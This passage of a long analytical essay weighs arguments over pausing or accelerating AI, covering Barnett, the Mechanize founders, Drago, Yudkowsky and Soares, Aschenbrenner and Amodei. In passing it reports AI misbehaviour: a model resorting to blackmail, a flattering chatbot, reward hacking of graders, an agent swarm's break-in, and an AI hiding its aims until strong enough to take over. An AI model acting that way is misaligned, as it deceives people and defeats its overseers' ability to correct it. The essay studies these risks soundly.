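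In a comment on Barnett's 2026 essay, Denkenberger made the more damaging objection that Barnett's conclusion holds only if an AI-run future would be worth almost exactly as much as a human-run one. If the future contains 10²³ lives, a difference of one part in 12 trillion is worth as much as the lives of the 8 billion people now alive. Denkenberger wrote that some people think AIs would do better than humans and most think they would do worse, but that it would be extraordinary if the two futures had the same value.

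Barnett replied in February 2026 that Denkenberger was assuming humans would keep control for billions of years if they prevented a takeover now. He thought it more realistic that they would only delay losing control, for an extremely short time by astronomical standards, which would make the stakes much smaller.

Denkenberger agreed that humans would probably lose control eventually, but pointed out that Barnett's argument required this to be certain. Suppose preventing a takeover gives humans only a one in a billion chance of keeping control permanently. If a future under AI would be just 1 percent worse than one under humans, that chance is still worth a trillion lives, more than 100 times the number of people alive today.

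This defeats the strict form of the replacement argument. Anyone who multiplies tiny probabilities by 10²³ lives will almost always find that control of the future matters far more than 8 billion lives, although the calculation could favor AIs if they would run the world better. Barnett is more convincing elsewhere in the essay, where he rejects this kind of multiplication. He notes that experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years, and he doesn't believe anyone can predict what an AI policy will do over billions of years.

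Charlie Guthmann replied that some long-term predictions are easier than others. Someone who had seen chimpanzees 5 million years ago and knew that humans would evolve might have guessed that humans would become dominant and that there would be fewer chimps. The example suggests that handing over control has lasting consequences, but it doesn't show whether they would be good from an impartial point of view. Barnett's doubt has more force on that second question.

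In 2024, Emre Kaplan suggested to Barnett that if nobody can tell whether a world run by AIs would be better or worse, we could wait and learn more, since the change would probably be irreversible. Kaplan thought a 2 percent better chance of a wonderful future was far more important than reaching it ten years sooner. Barnett replied that the same advice would have delayed the Industrial Revolution. Another commenter, Michael_PJ, thought caution might still have been the right attitude at the time, even though industrialization turned out well.

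### Legal but destitute

Peaceful disempowerment is good or neutral only if the result is tolerable for people, and people could become very poor without anyone breaking a law. One commenter asked Barnett to imagine that AIs bought up farmland and used it for something else, until large numbers of people could no longer provide for themselves. Barnett said that it would be bad if AIs caused a large fraction of humanity to become destitute and die, just as it would be if humans did.

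He didn't expect it to happen. He argued that automation would create so much wealth that providing for everyone would be easy. People could live on dividends, interest, asset sales, welfare, charity or family support. Some would still have jobs in which customers prefer a human, perhaps in childcare. He thought most people would have an adequate standard of living, if not an incredibly high one.

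The weakness in this answer is political, because great wealth makes it cheap to support everyone but somebody still has to decide to do it. People who own shares may be safe as long as the law protects their property, but those who own nothing would depend on welfare programs. After a full transfer of power, those programs would continue only if the AIs wanted them to. In Barnett's own 2023 scenario, AIs that start out content to serve people later change their values and stop listening to humans.

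A peaceful transfer can therefore be the first stage of the outcome he fears. People's consent at the start would be weak evidence of how AIs would treat them a few decades later, when they could no longer take the power back. In 2023 he hoped people could use AI to foresee and prevent the problem, and that hope is still reasonable. But they would have to act before giving up control, which might well mean slowing the transfer.

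### The trades he would make

In the 2026 essay, Barnett wrote that a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but that a ten-year delay would not be if it lowered the probability by only one point.

Both cases are easy to decide if only present lives count. Ten points of extinction risk amount to 820 million expected deaths, 13 times as many as would occur during a year of waiting. One point amounts to 82 million, while about 620 million people would die during ten years of waiting. The two cases work out to 10 points and 0.1 points per year of waiting, and most of the real disagreement falls between them. The break-even of 0.76 points per year is in that range, as are many of the estimates that informed people might give for a well-run pause.

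The trade he would accept is also impossible under his own estimate, because no delay can remove ten percentage points from a 4 percent risk. Removing all 4 points would justify a delay of at most a little over five years, again counting only present lives.

Barnett wrote that a decade's delay would mean nearly a billion deaths from disease and aging that faster medical progress might have prevented. That figure is too high, because at 170,000 deaths a day from all causes, about 620 million people would die in ten years. The number will rise as the population ages, but it would have to average nearly 100 million a year to reach a billion. The mistake doesn't affect his example, since 620 million is still far more than 82 million, but it would matter for a delay with larger benefits. To break even, a ten-year delay would have to reduce risk by about 12 percentage points if it meant a billion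 deaths, and by 7.6 if it meant 620 million. Someone who expected a reduction of ten points would therefore oppose the delay using Barnett's figure and favor it using the lower one.

In April 2024, Barnett said he didn't think he would cure aging if it required raising the probability of human extinction by 40 percentage points, "or something like that". He didn't say whether he would accept an increase of 10 or 20 points. Under Bostrom's simplest model, which counts only years of life, the cure would justify an increase of more than 80 points. Barnett is therefore much more cautious than someone who cares only about how long present people live. He has said he sympathizes with many of the intuitions behind longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future matter most.

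In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett called accelerating AI morally acceptable as long as people pair it with adequate safety measures, and said he did not favor it unconditionally. He praised the AI company Anthropic for trying to advance AI and make it safe at the same time. He wrote that AI could spare many of his relatives death or serious illness if it arrived soon, and that most people have loved ones in the same position.

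The commenter titotal asked how fast Barnett thought AI should go, since calling oneself an accelerationist implies that the present pace is too slow. The commenter added that people learn to live with a technology as it spreads, which is harder when everything changes at once. This is a problem for Barnett's argument about planes and elevators, which gives a reason to keep using AI widely and learning from the results. That supports opposing a pause but not going faster, because going faster leaves less time to learn from each failure.

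Another commenter, Guy Raveh, suggested speeding up specialized medical AI while slowing the development of general language models. Barnett rejected this in March 2026. He said that medical progress depends on whole industries, and that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners because they also needed large plants for liquefying helium. He thought that only general AI agents could do enough of the work, and that the same abilities made them dangerous. If he is right, people can't get most of the benefit without most of the risk. But his example also suggests that some of the delay in medicine comes from building factories and laboratories. If people kept building them during a pause, each year of the pause would delay cures by less than a year.

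### Who causes the harm

A critic called it careless and condemnable to impose such a risk on humanity because Barnett had personally judged it acceptable. Barnett replied that all moral decisions come down to what individuals find acceptable. He doubts that objective morality exists. He also said he wasn't persuaded that causing harm is worse than allowing it, at least in this context, so he didn't think AI companies needed special permission to take risks that the results could justify.

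In 2026, discussing Bostrom's paper, he drew a similar distinction himself. He argued that a scientist who retires early has declined to contribute to a cure, but a government that enforces a pause is like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. He said the difference mattered a lot for assigning blame. If it does, critics can apply the same distinction to companies that build dangerous AI, since those companies would be actively causing a risk. If only results matter, a government that delays medicine is no worse than one that declines to fund it, and policies should be compared only by how many people live or die.

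Larks, another reader of the 2026 essay, asked how much Barnett's conclusion depended on the belief that replacement by AI wouldn't be bad in the long run. Barnett's remarks about Bostrom's paper partly answer this. He said that his case for acceleration depended "in large part on the risk being low", but that he would reject the longtermist argument even if he thought the risks were higher, because it treats billions of living people as negligible.

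On extinction and violent takeover, Barnett's case for speed therefore rests mainly on his low risk estimate and his doubt that a pause would help. He also accepts some risk. In 2025 he said that the lives faster AI could save would justify going ahead even if a pause reduced the chance of a violent takeover. New evidence that such a takeover was likely and that delay could prevent it should weaken his case, but evidence that people were about to hand over power peacefully would not, because he hopes to help bring that about.

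## Mechanize: the argument that full automation is inevitable

Barnett made his case for speed in his own name, mostly on forums. He and his co-founders at the company Mechanize, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, have also jointly made a different argument, that AI will take over all human work whatever anyone decides. If they are right, trying to slow AI down seems futile, however dangerous AI is.

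### From measuring AI to building it

All three founders worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures how fast AI is advancing, studies why, and forecasts its effects. Besiroglu co-founded Epoch in 2022, according to Fortune, and was about to leave when the three announced Mechanize in April 2025. Given Epoch's focus, the label "former safety researcher" fits them loosely, as it does other forecasters.

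Mechanize sells training tasks to AI companies. Models learn to write software partly by attempting such tasks and earning a reward when they succeed. As The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* explains, each task consists of a prompt, a working codebase and a grader that checks whether the model succeeded. One engineer takes about a week to build a task, and most of the effort goes into making the grader fair, consistent and hard to cheat. The company started with software because code can be graded. Its long-term goal is "the full automation of valuable work across the economy", according to its website, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026).

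In early August 2026, Business Insider reported that Google was negotiating to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology, in a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Mechanize then had about 35 employees and had raised $9.1 million that year at a valuation of $500 million. Google had completed the hiring deal by September 12, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Business Insider. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile lists him as working since August at Google DeepMind, where Shah works on safety.

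### Why the founders think the destination is fixed

In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that developers face a false choice between building agents that replace workers and building tools that help them, because somebody will build the agents anyway. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

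Their first evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process now used to smelt aluminum. On the same day in 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a telephone patent and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice of an almost identical design. A German and a British engineer reportedly ran their first jet engines a month apart in 1937. The founders infer that an invention follows quickly once earlier discoveries have made it possible. They think GPT-4 fits this pattern, because enough computing power to train such a model became available only around 2020 and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

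They also compare civilizations that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés met the Aztecs in 1519, their societies had been isolated from each other for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farms, street grids, a concept of zero, currency, tax officials and standing armies. The founders conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which societies find sooner or later.

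People do hold back some technologies, such as nuclear power, which the founders say was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and dams supply energy at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to limit their spread. The founders also cite three controls that failed: Catholic monarchs' censorship of the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years.

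The founders think people cannot forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains. Human cloning looks like an exception, because it has been feasible for about a generation and nobody has developed it. The founders answer that cloning would take many decades to give a country any real advantage, so it has not yet tested anyone's restraint.

The founders think AI is such a technology. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without any workers. They apply the same reasoning to almost every job, so they expect AI that replaces people to outcompete AI that assists them, and they expect countries that refuse it to fall far behind.

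### A fixed destination without a fixed date

Even if the founders are right about all of this, full automation could arrive in 2035 or in 2060. Many people who want a slowdown are arguing about the date. Greenblatt, for instance, assumes that somebody builds the AI after his two-year pause. The founders concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible" for such a technology, so their argument works only against someone who hopes to prevent advanced AI forever.

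In Mechanize's own example of GPT-4, about two years passed between when somebody could have trained it and when OpenAI did. That is as long as Greenblatt's pause, and the history of aluminum and the telephone can't show whether such a delay would make AI safer.

Simultaneous invention suggests that delaying a technology can require restraint from everyone able to develop it. If Hall had never tried to smelt aluminum, Héroult would still have discovered the process that same year, so Hall's restraint would have gained no time. An AI company that stops while equally capable rivals continue is in much the same position. But nobody was trying to hold back aluminum or the telephone, so they are poor evidence about what governments could achieve together.

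The failed controls are better evidence, but smugglers could carry machine designs abroad, and encryption software spread over the internet. Training a leading AI system takes large data centers, so Bostrom could suggest sending inspectors to check that they are idle. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison because they require scarce materials, and most countries still don't have them. International control did not prevent nuclear weapons, but it may well have affected how many governments have them.

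The outcome may not be fixed either. The founders say that humanity will develop technologies in roughly the same way whatever it chooses, but their examples show only broad similarities, such as two societies both developing writing or two engineers both developing a jet engine. With AI, much depends on whether the system pursues what its users intend, which these examples don't address and which could differ between two equally capable systems. *human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this inevitability is what curtails human agency.

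The claim that full automation is inevitable also undermines the case for going faster. If other companies would do Mechanize's work on the same schedule, Mechanize doesn't bring any cure forward or save any lives. If Mechanize does make AI arrive sooner, it matters whether an earlier date is safer or more dangerous.

Suppose the 35-person company brings life-saving AI forward by a week. At 170,000 deaths a day, that could save about 1.2 million lives. But if losing a week of safety work raised the risk of extinction by more than about 0.015 percentage points, the expected deaths would exceed the lives saved, even without counting future people. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the founders need another reason to believe speed is safe.

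### The short case for speed

They give their reason for preferring an earlier date in a closing section of fewer than 200 words. They write that the gains from automating every job will probably far exceed the costs, so acceleration is desirable. The gains they list include material abundance, cures that could greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people now living, relief from chronic pain, and more capacity for joy. The only specific cost they mention is that human labor would lose its relevance. They don't discuss extinction, an AI takeover or misuse.

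This is mainly the argument from deaths again, with the benefit of better lives added, and it doesn't depend on full automation being inevitable. If humanity could avoid full automation, the cures would be just as good a reason to pursue it. If full automation were both inevitable and harmful, people would still have good reason to postpone it, just as the founders want AI to postpone death, which has been inevitable so far.

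### Choosing what comes first

In *Technocalvinism*, a reply published on October 28, Luke Drago (2025) compared the Mechanize founders' view to John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that work for individual people, so he has a business interest in his conclusion, as the founders do in theirs.

Drago disputes the Aztec example. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, although handcarts would have helped. The Incas loaded goods onto llamas instead of having them pull carts. Ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. He concludes that societies with similar means make different choices about what to develop and use.

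These cases are good evidence against the claim that everyone develops roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. They are weaker evidence against the founders' narrower claim about technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages, since a handcart may not have offered them. Drago objects that this narrower claim is impossible to refute, because whenever people do without a technology, someone can say that it wasn't decisive. He has a point, but the founders could fix the problem by naming decisive technologies in advance and setting a deadline for each, which they haven't done for AI.

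Drago's alternative is *differential technological development*, in which people who foresee harm from one technology speed up another that prevents the harm or does the same job more safely. His main example is renewable energy. Governments and investors supported it while it was uneconomic, and its costs fell as manufacturers produced more of it, until it could compete with fossil fuels. He also points out that AI itself got this kind of help when donors who expected no return funded OpenAI as a nonprofit, and when Google published the research behind today's language models even though secrecy would have been more profitable.

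He wants people to put the same effort into "augmentative" AI, which helps a person do a task without replacing them. He suggests models trained on one person's knowledge and loyal to that person, cheap models that small groups can run on their own computers, and superhuman tools for narrow scientific problems. He thinks such products would improve quickly because they have many potential customers. He warns that developers have to start now, since people who have lost their jobs to automation won't have much money to spend on these products.

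Most of these examples show people making a technology arrive sooner, which one company or government can do alone. Delaying a technology requires the cooperation of everyone who could build it, and Drago gives no comparable example of success. In his energy example, renewables became competitive long after fossil fuels had spread, but his approach requires augmentative AI to be established before full automation. He also has no firm answer to the robot cleaner example, since any tool that needs a person is limited by that person's time. Drago admits he can't guarantee his approach will work, and says Mechanize can't guarantee its forecast either.

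Drago is more convincing about the founders' own behavior. They end their essay by inviting software engineers to help accelerate the inevitable, and Drago notes that Marx also called the revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start it. The founders can reply that recruits would affect only when full automation arrives. That makes their position consistent, but it also implies that engineers who refuse to join might delay automation a little.

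Drago also raises a risk that the founders left out. Earlier in 2025, Barnett had guessed that human wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years. Mechanize answered on its blog that governments already redistribute income on a massive scale and that people would share widely in the new wealth. Drago replies that rulers who live off oil and don't need their people's work have mostly invested little in them. The founders may be right about redistribution, but their comparison should have included an outcome that one of them considers more likely than not within a century.

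### An attack on the case for catastrophe

Four weeks after Drago called their theory unfalsifiable, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), which makes the same complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI systems preferences that nobody chose, much as evolution left people with an unforeseeable taste for ice cream, and that once such systems are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want.

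The founders object that a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence can't be tested on anything that exists. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training data did not include, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly talk from a model trained to be friendly proves very little. The founders answer that a coworker who brings homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

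Yudkowsky and Soares list examples of bad behavior by real models: Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering. Mechanize's founders reply that such behavior is rare and always recognizably human, so it points to human drives rather than alien ones.

The founders also reject the comparison with evolution, for a reason close to Belrose and Pope's. Natural selection can act only on genes, which don't store what an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every part of a neural network directly. They think human learning is a better comparison. They conclude that "you do get what you train for", since children raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will reliably come to condemn it too.

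Mechanize's business complicates that conclusion. Its engineers work hard to make graders difficult to cheat because a model can otherwise earn its reward without doing the job. Training tends to produce whatever the grader rewards, which may differ from what the developer wanted. The founders know this and name reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) and flattery among the most plausible future risks. But a developer can correct a faulty grader only after noticing the fault.

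### Human drives and a first try

The point about human drives is less reassuring than the founders suggest. An AI doesn't need alien motives to be dangerous, since a selfish person with superhuman abilities could also cause a disaster. Nor is it reassuring that a model can imitate Hitler. The founders say that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans, but someone could reasonably refuse both.

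The most important disagreement is about learning from mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into the period before an AI could kill everyone, when engineers can experiment, and the period after, when any serious failure is final. Safety methods developed in the first period have to work on the first try in the second.

The founders doubt that there is a sharp line between the two. They point to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world, and expect AI systems to pass through similar intermediate stages, giving people time to notice and correct problems. They say language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

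The best reply is that practice on weaker systems makes people better at alignment but can't test the first situation in which an AI could succeed in taking over. That situation will arise even if capabilities rise smoothly. The intermediate stages will expose the danger only if an AI that would seize power later also misbehaves earlier. Shah, who shares much of the founders' confidence in gradual progress, had come to accept that an AI might do nothing suspicious until it was strong enough to take over.

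That reply makes it hard to justify a risk estimate near zero, but it doesn't justify near certainty of doom, because lessons from weaker systems might carry over to stronger ones. The founders are right that Yudkowsky and Soares need much more evidence for a claim as strong as theirs.

But the complaint about falsifiability applies to both sides. Someone who expects AI to stay controllable beyond human level and someone who expects it to turn on people may both predict capable, mostly helpful models until AI passes that level. If so, the good behavior of today's models doesn't favor either view. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay also objected to accepting only empirical evidence, a demand Yudkowsky had anticipated years earlier. An event that could happen only once requires some reasoning in advance. And refuting a bad argument for catastrophe,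 such as the counting argument Turner rejected, only returns people to what they believed before they heard it.

In the November essay, the founders deny that anyone has shown a disaster to be likely, so their October argument from inevitability does not mean that they expect a disaster and have resigned themselves to it. They reject the claim that AI will kill everyone "with very high probability", but they give no figure of their own. Someone could reject that claim while putting the risk at 1 percent or at 30 percent.

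### What Erdil and Besiroglu believe

Barnett's estimate of a few percent is therefore his alone, and his argument about AI successors appears in neither essay. By signing both, Erdil and Besiroglu committed themselves only to the views that developers can make AI safer by trial and correction, that the book's case for doom has almost no evidence behind it, and that the benefits of full automation justify speeding it up.

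The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in Mechanize, interviewed the two of them in 2025. In *You Better Mechanize*, a review of the interview, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he now understood why the founders had started the company. On his account, they thought AGI was relatively far off, the problems would be remarkably easy, and faster development would not make them harder. He added that they didn't mind some outcomes that he minded very much. Mowshowitz disagrees with the founders on all of this and describes them as a group, so his summary can't establish what either man thinks about any particular outcome.

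If his summary is accurate, the belief that speed doesn't make the problems harder may matter most. It implies that delay would do almost nothing to reduce risk, so a critic who persuaded Erdil or Besiroglu that catastrophe was more likely would still have to persuade them that waiting would help.

Erdil in particular has defended long timelines, which can support the same conclusion. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away can argue that a pause today would interrupt work on systems very different from the dangerous ones, and that safety researchers would still have plenty of time even if companies like Mechanize sped up AGI by a few years. At the present rate, more than 1.2 billion people would die in 20 years of waiting for AGI. But the argument about safety depends on AGI being far away. If it could arrive within a few years, speeding it up would use much of the time left for safety research,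 and Erdil would have to rely on the safety problems being easy.

Erdil's long timelines don't mean that he is optimistic about AGI itself, and it is unclear how likely he thinks catastrophe is once AGI exists. Besiroglu's views are even less clear, including whether he shares Erdil's timelines. Barnett has said that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low, but that doesn't show whether his co-founders would change course if they came to think the risk was high.

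## Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei: danger acknowledged, rivals feared

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei both did safety research at OpenAI. Both think AI could cause a catastrophe, and both want democracies to stay ahead of China in building AI. But in September 2026 Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, also called on the industry to slow down.

### A lead as a safety measure

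Aschenbrenner was on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on getting AI systems that are much smarter than humans to follow human intentions. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over allegations that he had leaked sensitive documents, according to Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024), a set of university slides. That June he published a book-length series of essays, *Situational Awareness*, on his website For Our Posterity.

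Aschenbrenner's argument starts with military power. He expected AI to take over AI research and improve very quickly until it became superintelligent, giving its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He said in an interview quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) that the survival of liberal democracy would be at stake.

Aschenbrenner thought China was still a serious competitor and that American labs were helping it by treating security as an afterthought. He wanted the labs to protect their research secrets and model weights from foreign governments, because a lead is worth little if a spy can copy the model. He said this would take an immense effort and that the labs were not on track to do it.

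Aschenbrenner called the control of AI systems much smarter than people an unsolved technical problem. He thought researchers could solve it, but warned that things could easily go wrong if AI improved very fast, and that failure "could easily be catastrophic." According to an online outline of *Situational Awareness*, he didn't expect RLHF, the training method Belrose praised, to work on superhuman systems. He hoped researchers could align models somewhat smarter than themselves and then use those models to automate alignment research.

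That work takes time, and a country with a two-year lead can stop for six months to fix a problem without being overtaken, which a two-month lead wouldn't allow. Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States should build superintelligence first, guard it closely, and be ready to use part of its lead for safety work. He expected the government to take charge of the effort, probably after it recognized the stakes around 2027.

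Aschenbrenner thinks a safe outcome requires the United States to be in the lead, so his case for speed doesn't depend on a low risk estimate or trade safety for cures. In the comparison from the first section, he would say that the risk goes up if the United States alone delays.

But his argument supports a large American lead over China, which doesn't require reaching superintelligence early. If America gets there two years before China, it has two years to work on safety, whether it arrives in 2030 or 2035. Better security widens the lead without bringing superintelligence sooner. Faster American research widens it only if China doesn't speed up by the same amount.

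### Growing through a dangerous period

Aschenbrenner had already argued for speed on safety grounds in 2020, while at Columbia University. He wrote the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth* alone, and the economist Philip Trammell joined him for later versions.

In the 2020 model, technology makes people richer and also creates ways to destroy civilization. Richer people are more willing to pay for safety, because extra goods matter less to them and they have more to lose. As a result, the yearly risk of catastrophe rises to a peak and then falls. Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be near the peak, in a "time of perils" when people are advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to pay for protection.

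Faster growth makes the next few years more dangerous, but it also ends the dangerous period sooner. If the yearly risk is constant during that period,

**chance of survival = (1 − yearly risk)^(number of years)**

Suppose the period lasts 50 years with a 1 percent risk each year. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 40 percent. If growth twice as fast cuts the period to 25 years and raises the yearly risk to 1.5 percent, the chance falls to about 31 percent. If the yearly risk doubles to 2 percent, the advantage disappears. (All these figures are invented.)

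In the 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner also found that an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avoid, however fast growth is, if a bigger economy adds a lot of risk and safety research quickly yields less and less. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner found that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth can increase consumption and reduce risk at the same time.

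The model works best for dangers that exist every year, such as nuclear arsenals. It doesn't fit a one-time danger like the launch in Bostrom's model, where launching sooner doesn't reduce the risk.

Carl Shulman raised another objection, which a commenter named Buck quotes in a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Shulman said the model treats policy on existential risk as one collective decision by the whole world, weighing consumption against danger. This is a serious problem for using the 2020 paper to support *Situational Awareness*. A richer world in the paper chooses to buy more safety, but each country in a race may want more safety and still refuse to buy it because a rival might pull ahead.

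### Amodei before the slowdown

Amodei trained as a biologist and moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to find treatments for major diseases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls working on AI's risks as early as 2016. That year he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used a cleaning robot to show how an AI can satisfy its instructions in the wrong way. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. He later led research at OpenAI and left to co-found Anthropic.

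In a 2023 podcast interview, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at 10 to 25 percent. He included misuse and conflict between states as well as failures of the AI itself. At an Axios event in September 2025, he gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly." Neither figure is an estimate of extinction risk, and he gave no time frame for either, so they can't be compared directly with Barnett's 4 percent or Belrose and Pope's 1 percent.

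Amodei has always discussed AI's benefits at length. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described what could happen if powerful AI went well. In a February 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he compared such AI to a new country of 10 million people, all as able as Nobel Prize winners in any field. He expected it to greatly speed up science and economic growth, but also to help gather intelligence and control drone swarms. *Machines of Loving Grace* also proposed that democracies gain a clear lead in AI, partly by limiting their rivals' access to chips.

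By January 2026 Amodei had shifted his emphasis to the dangers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he called the arrival of powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and wrote that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. He disliked the near-religious language of some people who predict doom. He also wrote in the essay that some or all of the risks might never materialize, and that governments and companies should intervene as surgically as possible. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticized the essay for accepting a race on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

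Anthropic applied the same reasoning to its own rules. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models improve, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

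The old pledge would have applied however close the competition was. Under the new policy, Anthropic could continue development with inadequate safeguards if a competitor was about to catch up. This follows from the view that a pause by one company only changes who reaches powerful AI first. But companies are most tempted to neglect safety when competition is close, so the policy removed the pledge when it would have mattered most.

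### An extra year or two

In September, seven months after the policy change, Amodei asked for a slowdown. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that two things had convinced him. One was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. He thought it had drastically sped up progress since roughly that summer. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

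He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

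Amodei thought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment work. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compared studying their alignment problems to learning human psychology from bacteria. He described current models, by contrast, as an almost endless source of insight.

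Belrose and Barnett also argued that safety researchers learn from real systems, and gave this as a reason not to pause. Amodei agrees that researchers learn this way, but he thinks the systems worth studying now exist, and that slowing down gives researchers more time with them before more dangerous ones replace them.

His view of the risk changed in some respects. He thought dangerous abilities were arriving sooner, and he saw the break-in as evidence that current training can produce badly misaligned swarms. But his public statements don't show whether his overall probability of catastrophe rose or fell from the 25 percent he gave in 2025. His view of delay changed most clearly. In 2023 he thought a delay would achieve very little, but in 2026 he thought it would achieve a great deal.

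Amodei was still not hopeful about China. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him calling a global agreement to pause "unlikely". He also wanted democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so they would have room to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backed restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, as well as measures against *distillation*, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another company's model.

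In November, Amodei objected to the idea of a fixed probability of disaster, which he compared to rolling grim cosmic dice. He argued that the risk depends on what people do. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei added that the right choices can make the risks "very small."

Amodei's optimism about careful work doesn't contradict his 25 percent risk estimate. Suppose the risk is 5 percent if companies and governments are careful and 45 percent if they aren't, and both are equally likely (these figures are invented). The overall risk is then 25 percent, though care could still bring it down to 5. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. He has a point, because the risk with careful work can be low only if alignment methods work on superhuman systems, and Amodei needs evidence for that as much as Belrose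 and Pope did.

Amodei also feels the harm of delay. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Counting only people alive now, a two-year delay has to lower the risk of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. Someone who thinks extinction makes up a fair part of a 25 percent risk, and that two years would "greatly reduce" that risk, can easily accept the delay.

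### Fourteen days

Anthropic then delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company wanted to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Amodei still considered a halt or a pause hard to achieve and undesirable.

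He also proposed a legal speed limit. When a company finishes a model much more capable than earlier ones, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. Anthropic would try a voluntary wait of 14 days, during which it could still use the new model for safety work.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) could hardly believe how little this was. He had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50 km/h, but after the November essay he revised that to 85. Häggström still wanted the driver to stop.

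Häggström assumes, as an optimistic case, that AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level once it starts improving itself. Amodei's proposed law, with six waits of 60 to 90 days, would add about 12 to 18 months, so it could deliver something like his extra year. His company's voluntary version, with six waits of 14 days, would add only 12 weeks. These totals are upper limits, because older models can keep working on the next generation while the newest one waits.

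A company acting alone may not be able to offer much more than six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. It also notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. If six weeks is a large sacrifice for the company whose chief executive called for the slowdown, an extra year will have to come from governments.

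### How far a lead can stretch

Amodei wants democracies to slow down and stay ahead. Whether they can do both depends on how large their lead is and on how much a slowdown would also slow China.

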